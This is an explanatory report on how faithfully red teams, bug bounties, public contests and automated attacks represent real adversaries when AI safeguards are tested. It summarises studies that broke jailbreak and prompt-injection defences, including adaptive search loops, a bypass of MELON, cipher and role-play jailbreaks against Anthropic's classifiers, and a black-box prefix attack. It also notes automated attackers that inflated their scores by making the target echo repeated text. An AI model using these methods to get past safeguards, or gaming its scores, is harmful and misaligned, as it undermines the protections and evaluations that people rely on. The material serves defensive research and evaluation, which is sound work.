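# How faithfully in-house simulated attackers represent real adversaries in AI safety testing

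## What a simulated attacker is and how it can differ from a real one

Companies that develop AI models try to keep people from using them for serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. The measures they take to prevent this are called safeguards. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model: classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they flag as dangerous), monitoring of what users do over time, and account bans. Before release, developers can't see how well safeguards work against real criminals, who don't have the model yet, so they have a person or a program play the criminal's part.

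A simulated attacker is a person, team or program that the organisation under test employs, hires or builds to play an adversary. Its fidelity is how closely it matches real attackers in goals, skill, access, resources, methods and constraints. A developer who announces a null result, meaning that the simulated attacker did not succeed, usually also implies that real attackers are similar to the testers or weaker.

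The best-known simulated attacker is the red team, a group that attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s when modelling Soviet behaviour.

### Who plays the attacker

A developer's own staff and contractors do much of the testing. They mostly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that unblock a wide range of forbidden requests, because anyone who learns one can reuse it without skill. Many developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The British government has its own testers at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025),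 the institute's work on safeguards covers models before and after release.

Crowdworkers and experts work under very different conditions. In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and could access the model only through a programming interface. Experts in two of the exercises worked for six or seven months before release. Experts also sometimes had versions of a model without its guardrails.

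A simulated attacker can also be a program. The simplest programs send a fixed list of prompts and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the forbidden result. An analyst at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources and judged that such fixed processes mimic human testers poorly. A person whose attempt fails tries something else. Unlike a fixed list, real adversaries can also mount adaptive attacks, which they design or adjust using knowledge of the defence. Many newer tools therefore use one AI system to attack another.

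When a model acts as an agent that reads web pages and email for a user, testers may simulate an attacker who never talks to the model. This attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads to make it do what the attacker wants, a technique known as prompt injection.

Other simulated attackers look less like hackers. In uplift trials, volunteers attempt part of a dangerous task with or without an AI system, so that researchers can estimate how much more an attacker could do with the system than with other available tools. In control evaluations, researchers tell an AI model to act as a saboteur and test whether the surrounding safeguards would contain it. To test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, the developer's staff retrain it to be as harmful as they can make it, because an outsider could do the same.

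### One test, from threat model to claim

A test starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they can access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary developer as its example. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The novice makes an "attempt" by spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route.

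Experts first write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would make. A red team tries to get them answered despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each member has gotten answered over time. The developer then uses these times to estimate risk. As an invented example, suppose a novice using a model without safeguards would get 100 useful answers in 10 days, and the red team's results indicate that evading the safeguards 100 times would add 40 days. The novice would then need 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then.

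Expected yearly harm is *R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*. Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attempts last. The uplift is *R* with the safeguarded model minus *R* with no model. If the uplift stays below a threshold, the developer can claim that the model adds no more risk than that. UK AISI would like developers to publish such justifications, with redactions where necessary.

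One of the claim's many premises directly concerns fidelity. Members of the red team must be more competent on average than individual novices, with competitive resources and good incentives. Clymer and colleagues propose supporting this premise with facts about hiring, pay and access, rather than by comparing contractors and novices on the same task.

### Where the match can fail

Simulated and real attackers can differ in their goals, skill, access, time, money, fear of being caught or banned, legal and ethical limits, numbers, and chance to adapt after release. Any of these differences can make a test too lenient, and several can also make it too harsh.

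A real attacker wants some result in the world, whereas a tester wants a good score. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Staff who own shares in the company stand to gain if the release goes ahead, so Clymer and colleagues would keep equity holders off the red team and pay its members a bonus for raising the estimated risk. Their testers may also pick the easiest requests, while a real novice with a project needs particular answers in a particular order. A real attacker also doesn't have to use the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that adversaries attack the weakest link in a whole system, including ordinary software, and critics have faulted jailbreak research for ignoring whether a web search would turn up the same content.

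Developers can hire skilled people to simulate attackers, but those people may be less skilled than some real adversaries. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a nation state's specialists, whose skill is hard for evaluators to estimate because the information is classified.

A simulated attacker can have access to more or less information than a real one. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 industry practitioners and concluded that academic researchers often assume an attacker has information that is seldom available in practice. A developer can also easily give its red team too little information, for example by not showing it a description of the safeguards that the developer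 plans to publish at launch.

A simulated attacker may have less time than a real one, and persistence makes attacks more likely to succeed. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts, so a test that stops after one attempt is a poor guide to what a patient adversary could do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. It separately defines a non-state attacker targeting the developer itself as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The two figures serve different purposes, but comparing them suggests how much shorter a test can be than a serious campaign.

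Attackers on a commercial service also risk losing their accounts, which red teams don't unless the organisers build in that risk. Clymer and colleagues simulate it by adding time to the tester's record for every ban that would have happened, though nobody loses an account in the main test. A separate team works out how long it takes to get round the identity checks. That team can't break the law, for example by stealing an identity, so experts must estimate how much time illegal methods would save. Law and ethics also limit the task itself. Developers don't want testers to make a pathogen, so testers work on a harmless proxy, which is another difference between the test and the real threat.

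Simulated and real attackers also differ in number. A popular model has millions of users, and Clymer and colleagues note that people with no harmful intent find and share jailbreaks, which a novice can then use ready-made. If ten experts each have an independent 5% chance of finding a certain hole, together they have a 40% chance. Ten thousand amateurs with an independent 0.1% chance each are almost certain to find it. A red team whose members are better than the average attacker can therefore still miss a hole that the crowd will find.

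The crowd also has no time limit, so Clymer and colleagues have their red team keep working after release, searching the internet and buying jailbreaks on black markets as a criminal might. In a simulation with example numbers, a universal jailbreak that appears after release takes three months to push risk over the threshold, which leaves time for a developer that can respond within one month. They acknowledge that the scheme fails for harms that take only a few days and is hard to justify when a few answers are enough to cause harm.

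### Typical and worst-case attackers

How much these differences matter depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to forecast what typical attackers will achieve, the simulated attacker needs to resemble the people a developer expects to face, with similar means and habits. Other tests use a worst-case attacker, with every advantage a real one could plausibly have and perhaps more, to set an upper bound on what real attackers could achieve. If this attacker fails, weaker ones should fail too. Specialists with full knowledge of the defence can give a valid bound even if they resemble no real attacker, provided they are at least as strong as real attackers in every respect that matters.

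Red teams in computer security tend to simulate a typical attacker, copying the goals, resources and techniques of particular groups. Research on fooling machine-learning models has mostly assumed a stronger attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defences, recommends that any threat model grant the attacker at least knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm and the ability to query it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) justifies giving a red team extra advantages on the more practical ground that a bad actor might put in much more effort than the team.

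Reading one kind of result as the other misleads people. If a safeguard stops a typical attacker and the developer reports this as a bound, the public is falsely reassured, because the test didn't include the stronger attackers that the claim covers. Readers are falsely alarmed if they take a worst-case attacker's success as a forecast when no real attacker has the access it needed.

Network intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins in network traffic, provides an example of the false alarm. Researchers attack machine-learning detectors using gradients, which show how to alter an input to change the model's verdict. Calculating them requires access to the model's inner workings. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders lack this access to a deployed detector. It also cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew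 of no concrete evidence that any real attacker had evaded detection this way. Most defences against the method nonetheless require substantial resources. Clymer and colleagues see a similar danger in their own field, where overly conservative tests could be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

Even a very strong simulated attacker can also miss a threat altogether if the threat model leaves it out, and more skill or time won't help. CSET compares this to a bank that hires a team to test its vault. A bank that fears burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope, while one that fears someone might persuade an employee to open the vault gives it personnel files. However good the team with the lockpicks is, it won't learn whether an employee can be persuaded. Similarly, a test in which outsiders trick an AI office assistant into emailing confidential data does not cover the chance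 that the assistant wrecks the company's systems while working for an honest user.

### Should research follow real attackers?

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), all at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, think that much academic red teaming has drifted away from the threats that matter. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* argues that research should prioritize "what real attackers might do", because an experiment is relevant to real harm only if its assumptions about the attacker approximate a real danger. They want researchers to specify, before they begin, whether the attacker is the user or a third party who can reach an agent's environment, what the attackers want and why, how many there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can keep probing it.

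Which attacks are worth testing depends on how people use the model and what access the attacker has. For chatbots, Wang and colleagues would test conversations first, because users hold long conversations and models that developers have hardened against single hostile messages remain highly vulnerable over several turns. For a closed model, they would assume the attacker can make only a limited number of queries, because the company can ban users and fix vulnerabilities. If the attacker has the model's weights, they would assume retraining, since a few steps of it generally break the safeguards, making elaborate prompts unnecessary. They make an exception for developers who use full access to harden a model before offering it behind an interface.

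They also warn against trusting scores. A team that writes one jailbreak that works and then stops will report that the model failed 100% of the time. If the team also tries 99 that don't work, it will report 1%, even though the model is just as vulnerable.

Their position paper does not measure how much published attacks differ from real ones. Sinha and colleagues support a similar view with a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported the preparatory stage in which computer-security teams agree on goals, rules and a threat model with the system's owner. This is evidence of limited planning, but only indirect evidence that simulated attackers resemble real ones poorly.

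A harder objection is that research that copied only past attacks would always be late, because new models give attackers options that nobody has used yet. Wang and colleagues partly meet this objection by asking red teams to anticipate future risks, and Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models that are thorough and grounded in reality. But once speculation is allowed, somebody has to judge which worst cases deserve a test, because the behaviour of real attackers no longer determines this.

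### Three ways of checking fidelity

One way to match a simulated attacker to real ones is to build it from intelligence about them. Sinha and colleagues recommend frequently updated profiles of particular threat actors, drawn from shared threat intelligence and a system's own logs. These profiles will be most accurate for attackers that someone has already noticed.

Another is to compare the simulated attacker's methods with records of real attacks, as Apruzzese and colleagues did for gradients. However, some attacks recorded as real may not be. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) surveyed supposedly real-world attacks on machine-learning systems, most of them from MITRE Atlas, a public catalogue. Its reasons for discounting such cases include that academics carried out the attack without malice, and that the adversary would have had to pass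 up an easier route to the same end. A red team modelled on cases like these would only resemble other simulations.

The last check compares what the test predicted with what happened after release. If a red team estimates that a jailbreak takes 40 days to find and one turns up on a forum within a week, the simulated attacker was too weak. This is the most direct check of the three, but it comes too late to inform the release decision. It also works poorly for rare catastrophes, because years without an incident could reflect good safeguards, luck or a lack of serious attackers.

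### Can red teaming carry regulation?

Governments began to rely on red teaming before anyone had settled these questions. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times. Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming was "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes", and observed that the order's definition did not specify who should take part, what resources they should have, or what should follow from the findings.

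Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises. Each exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision against release. The companies instead proposed or made repairs, often with too little detail for outsiders to judge whether the repairs worked. Feffer and colleagues add that an internal team may have a conflict of interest that keeps it from ever recommending a halt, while an external team usually lacks the power to impose one. They conclude that red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater". The sample is small and selective, and a decision to release after repairs can be sound, but the complaint about vagueness does not depend on the sample. Feffer and colleagues also want organisers to say whether the testers' resources realistically mirror the adversary's.

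European rules have since moved some way towards that. According to CSET, the voluntary Code of Practice helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and to test safeguards under adversarial pressure. In most cases they must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The European Commission lists qualifying credentials, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. The Code's appendix on evaluations contains no method for finding out how capable the misusers are.

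## Twelve published defences attacked again by other researchers

Researchers who propose a defence for language models usually publish it with their own test of it. Other people can then attack the same defence to see how much the published result depended on who played the attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper's fourteen authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and it later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference. The original researchers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

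### How the inventors had tested their defences

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of published attacks that worked on older models. Some also run an optimiser, a program that searches for successful attacks automatically, but they tend to use a general-purpose one, give it little computing power and not adapt it to the defence.

Testing with a fixed list of attacks can make even an unprotected model look safe. AgentDojo is a widely used prompt-injection test in which an AI agent does office tasks with email, calendars and chat, and it comes only with fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran its standard attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and the attack never succeeded. Their own search found working attacks in 75% of cases. A useless defence added to GPT-5 Mini would therefore have got a perfect score against the standard attack.

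### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores each by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising ones, and updates its method of proposing new ones. Much of the adaptation to a particular defence happens in the scoring. One of the twelve defences, for example, includes a secret check, so the attacker scored texts on passing that check as well as on getting the forbidden result.

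Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four forms. The first uses gradients. It is unreliable because the change a gradient indicates rarely corresponds to an actual word, so the program has to use the nearest one. It is also slow. GCG, a well-known version, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence.

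In the reinforcement learning method, a second language model wrote the attacks. It received the target's answer and a score, tried again up to five times in a session, and went through 32 sessions per target. Training then made high-scoring approaches more likely. The attacker had no safety training and could read the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

In their version of random search, a program keeps a pool of earlier attempts, a language model rewrites a sample of them, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. The best go back into the pool, and the process repeats for up to 800 queries. People can follow the same loop by hand, writing an attack, watching what happens and revising it.

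Automated attackers sometimes score well without achieving the goal. One learned that repeating a string many times made the target likely to echo it, which earned a high score without showing anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Results for each family of defence

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a defensive text optimised against known attacks. RPO failed against 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of gradient attacks on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

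Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Reinforcement learning broke Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested. MetaSecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the search raised that rate to 96%.

Four defences are filters meant to recognise malicious text: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The remaining two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat and flags any input that makes it fail. The reinforcement learning attack bypassed it every time. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions, since those must have come from planted instructions. The search attack beat MELON in 76% of cases on one model without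 any knowledge of its design. With full knowledge of the design, the attacker could write instructions that took effect only in the real run, which raised the success rate to 95%.

The table gives the success rates that Nasr and colleagues measured on 80 AgentDojo cases, for two of the four models they tried.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
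|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. They expect that a bigger budget would close the gap, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. PIGuard also resisted attacks better than the other filters, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 74% without any defence.

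A different team, Zhan, Fang and colleagues, had earlier reported a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they examined, with success rates consistently above 50%.

### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues ran the human version of the loop as an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge asked participants to plant text that would make an AgentDojo agent carry out the attacker's task. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or that it might be defended.

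Participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison is biased towards the participants, because it combines the results of up to several hundred people but counts only a single run of the program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

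The success rate per submission gives a very different impression. With MELON protecting a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. A company that reported the 0.4% would be describing a real obstacle, but the same challenge counts as broken. For some other pairs of model and defence, the success rate was higher with the defence than without. These rates are a poor measure of a defence's strength because participants varied widely in skill, and because prizes for short attacks led people who had already succeeded to keep submitting shorter versions.

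### Why inventors under-test their own defences

Convenience is part of the explanation. A published list of attacks is almost free to run, and researchers can use it to compare their results with other people's. Strong automated attacks take a lot of computing, and skilled human testers are even more expensive.

Incentives probably matter too, although neither Nasr and colleagues nor the earlier studies measure them. Researchers who propose a defence are often the people best placed to find its weaknesses, but they need it to work in order to publish it, and further attacks can only make their result worse. Researchers who re-test other people's defences have the opposite incentive, since failed attacks are harder to publish. However, a successful attack is easier to trust than a failed one, because the defence's inventors can run it themselves.

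Telling inventors to use adaptive attacks doesn't solve the problem, as earlier research on image classifiers showed. In that field, an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture so that a model mislabels it. The 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients* pressed researchers to test defences against attackers who know the design, and by 2020 nearly all of them did, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got round all of them. The inventors of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

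Many of the original tests were called adaptive but were not, because inventors commonly reused an attack designed to break an earlier defence without considering what breaking the new one would require. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that published attacks encouraged this, because papers showed the final successful attack but not how it was developed.

One defence deliberately scrambled the gradients that attackers rely on. Its inventors ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and reported that the strongest version of the defence still labelled 50% of pictures correctly. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the scrambling by averaging the gradients over 20,000 slightly altered copies of each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defence used a separate detector for each type of object. Its inventors had written a sensible adaptive attack, but it tried to fool many detectors when fooling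 one would have been enough. Correcting this reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, so the defence still had some value, but its inventors had overstated it almost threefold.

Tramèr and colleagues also offered an informal rule that, for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving known attacks is therefore little evidence that a defence is strong, however many are tried. They concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues automated part of that work with a language model given information about the defence, although their human contestants still found attacks that the automated search missed.

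### How far the choice of attacker moves the result

Scale AI ran an early comparison of human and automated attacks, reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hired experienced red teamers to attack four defences, all applied to a small model of that time. Each tester used an ordinary chat window and had up to 30 minutes per harmful request, with no limit on the number of turns. Up to three people tried each of 240 requests. The six automated attacks each used a single message.

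People succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on the defence. On the three defences where Li and colleagues ran the automated attacks themselves, at least one of the six programs succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68% of the requests. More than 90% of the human successes took more than one turn. Li and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations, without the models' answers.

Nasr and colleagues later attacked Circuit Breakers, one of the four defences in the Scale AI study. No single automated attack in that study beat it more than about 5% of the time, but people with half an hour beat it 52% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker in 2025 beat it every time. The experiments differed in their details, but changing the attacker accounts for almost all of the rise from 5% to 100%.

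The choice of attacker may even change which defence looks better. Cygnet, a commercial relative of Circuit Breakers, had withstood every comparable automated attack in its developers' tests, but human testers broke it more often than they broke Circuit Breakers. In a separate experiment, the same kind of testers attacked a model from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They succeeded less often despite having no time limit, perhaps because they had no technical training in biosecurity.

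Li and colleagues warn that their study is not a fair comparison of human and automated attackers. The people had more turns and cost far more, while some of the programs had access to the model's internals. Newer models also appear vulnerable to repeated attempts. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, tested 15 models and concluded that single-turn benchmarks systematically understate this risk.

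*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, more cleanly isolates the effect of adapting. It set three language models against one another as attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, such as persuading an AI reviewer to accept a rejected paper. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started afresh each round. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defending model. By the fifteenth, the figure was 7.9% to 16.8% and still rising.

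More attempts alone could raise the success rate, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no record of them won none. Success also varied with the attacking model. Against Claude Opus 4.6, another copy of Opus won 14.3% of contests and GPT-5.4 won 2.9%.

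They also replayed successful attacks, and the results show why lists of old attacks are such weak tests. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model the attacker had developed them against, and in 12% of trials against other models.

The benchmark is biased both for and against the attacker. Jain and colleagues adjusted the scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which probably widens the gap between the first round and the fifteenth. The attacker also benefits because the defender keeps no memory of earlier rounds. Adding that memory in a test on three scenarios cut the success rate from 57% to 31%. But the attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack, which a human criminal would not do.

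### Whether these attackers are too strong

Few criminals will train a language model to defeat one particular filter, so the developers of a broken defence could object that the new tests are unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed plentiful computing power because they wanted to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure in the way that good encryption is.

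The researchers gave the attacker some generous advantages. The search had access to a filter's confidence that a text was malicious, and it could fail hundreds of times without losing an account. A criminal who hides instructions on a web page usually can't see the filter's score or the agent's reasoning, unless they can test the attack on a copy of the system.

But much weaker attackers also did well. When the search succeeded on AgentDojo, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The contestants had not been told about the defences, and Scale AI's testers took 13 to 17 minutes on average to achieve a successful jailbreak. A patient amateur with some skill could carry out attacks on this scale.

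A successful worst-case attack shows that someone with the stated access and effort can find a way through the defence. That is enough to refute a near-zero success rate presented as an upper limit, but it does not predict how often real attackers will succeed. For people who only copy old jailbreaks from the internet, testing against a fixed list might give a better forecast, though neither test shows what criminals actually type. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested each one with its inventor's own procedure and the attack they thought most likely to work.

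If a strong attack fails, the test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it, because a better attacker might still succeed.

The twelve defences also don't represent everything in use. Most came from research papers, and none were the classifiers that Anthropic runs on its own models. Nasr and colleagues also left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Planted text can't change such a plan, so their attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these systems suit a limited range of tasks and that a fair test would need scenarios in which the plan depends on what the agent reads. Five of them co-wrote the CaMeL paper, which is a reason for other researchers to run that test.

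*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since 2024 towards fixed rules outside the model that control what an agent may do. The developers of several such systems report that they stopped almost all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Attackers have less to exploit in rules that don't depend on the model's judgement than in a filter, but AgentDojo's built-in attacks are the fixed ones that GPT-5 Mini resisted with no defence.

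## Anthropic's classifiers: human testers, a public contest and an automated attack

Nasr and colleagues left out the classifiers that Anthropic uses to protect its Claude models. Invited hackers, members of the public, government specialists and an automated program have all attacked these classifiers. Anthropic revised the classifiers along the way, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they varied enormously with the attacker. Hundreds of people in a public contest found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, and the program later produced one for $330.

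### The classifiers and their threat model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The threat it addresses is an attacker without expert training who wants a model's help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This attacker can't tell a right answer from a wrong one and needs detailed help with many separate steps, so the work focused on universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

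The classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. A language model uses the list to write a large set of example requests and answers, many of them translated, reworded or written in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic uses these examples to train an input classifier, which reads the user's request, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high.

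Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same work, reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers running. Some were designed to evade classifiers, but the list was fixed.

### The invited testers

Anthropic ran a two-month bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for their experience, free time and ethical judgement. About 183 actively took part, including professors, professional red teamers and motivated beginners. Anthropic described the system's design to them and gave them ten forbidden questions about weapons.

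A universal jailbreak had to get all ten questions answered, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A language model graded the answers against checklists drawn from an unguarded model's answers. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered, and testers could usually revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

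Sharma and colleagues estimated that testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs and calibrated it against the hours that testers claimed, which may have been too high. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six in half detail, and none answered more than five in full detail.

The prototype that produced the null result was impractical to release because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

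Many of the best reports exploited the grader more than they defeated the classifiers. Testers reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or obtained answers so long that some of the text matched the checklist. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to get answers to every question, but only because a software fault let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier itself had worked, though that distinction would not have mattered to a real attacker.

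The software developer Simon Willison objected to the rule for success, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. The rule follows from the threat model, in which an attacker needs help with every step of making a weapon. If there are ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, which was the best tester's rate, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues make a fuller calculation that also credits partial answers. But their calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and it applies only to an attacker who needs help with all of them. A trained chemist who is stuck on two steps might manage with a partial jailbreak, so Willison's objection is strongest for attackers whom the threat model leaves out.

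### The public contest

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone try for a week to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 13,960 users and more than 800,000 chats. Its main figures cover only the 339 people who got past at least one question. They accounted for more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass them all and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Four participants passed every question on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline, and paid the winners $55,000 in all. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous substances.

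The invited testers had found no universal jailbreak in a similar number of hours. But the contest had fewer questions, all in one field, and an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, so the difference in results doesn't prove that the public was the stronger attacker. A criminal could only find out whether an answer was detailed enough by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas normally it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix any weakness they found.

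### Government specialists

Testers from UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had much more information than either group. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them prototypes before release, versions of the model without safeguards, design documents and the classifiers' scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. They also built a program that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

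In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work with several developers, Xander Davies used the time needed to break a model as a rough measure of progress. The team broke one model in about 10 minutes with a published attack, but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The team had still broken every model it had tested.

UK AISI's next attack did without the classifiers' scores, which ordinary customers don't see.

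### An attack that needs only a yes or no

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) described an automated attack whose only feedback from each query is whether the classifier blocked it. The attack produces a prefix, a string of seemingly random text that makes the classifier let through a harmful request placed after it.

The main difficulty for such an attacker is telling whether a change to the prefix has helped. Almost every early attempt against a strong classifier fails, and two failed prefixes look equally bad even if one is much closer to working.

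Boundary Point Jailbreaking gets round this by replacing one hard target with a series of easier ones. It first scrambles the harmful request so heavily that the classifier sometimes lets it through. It then looks for prefixes that do well on the scrambled version, and repeats the search on less and less scrambled versions until it reaches the original. At each stage it also looks for "boundary points", which are test requests that get past the classifier with some of the current prefixes but not with others. Because the prefixes differ in their success on these requests, a single yes or no from the classifier helps the attacker compare them.

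Davies and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of the search, that test requests on which all the prefixes get the same result can't affect how the prefixes rank, so those queries are wasted. They also tried the method on a simple classifier they had built. Random prefixes never worked, but the method succeeded after about 25,000 to 30,000 queries, five times faster on average than using the series of easier targets without boundary points.

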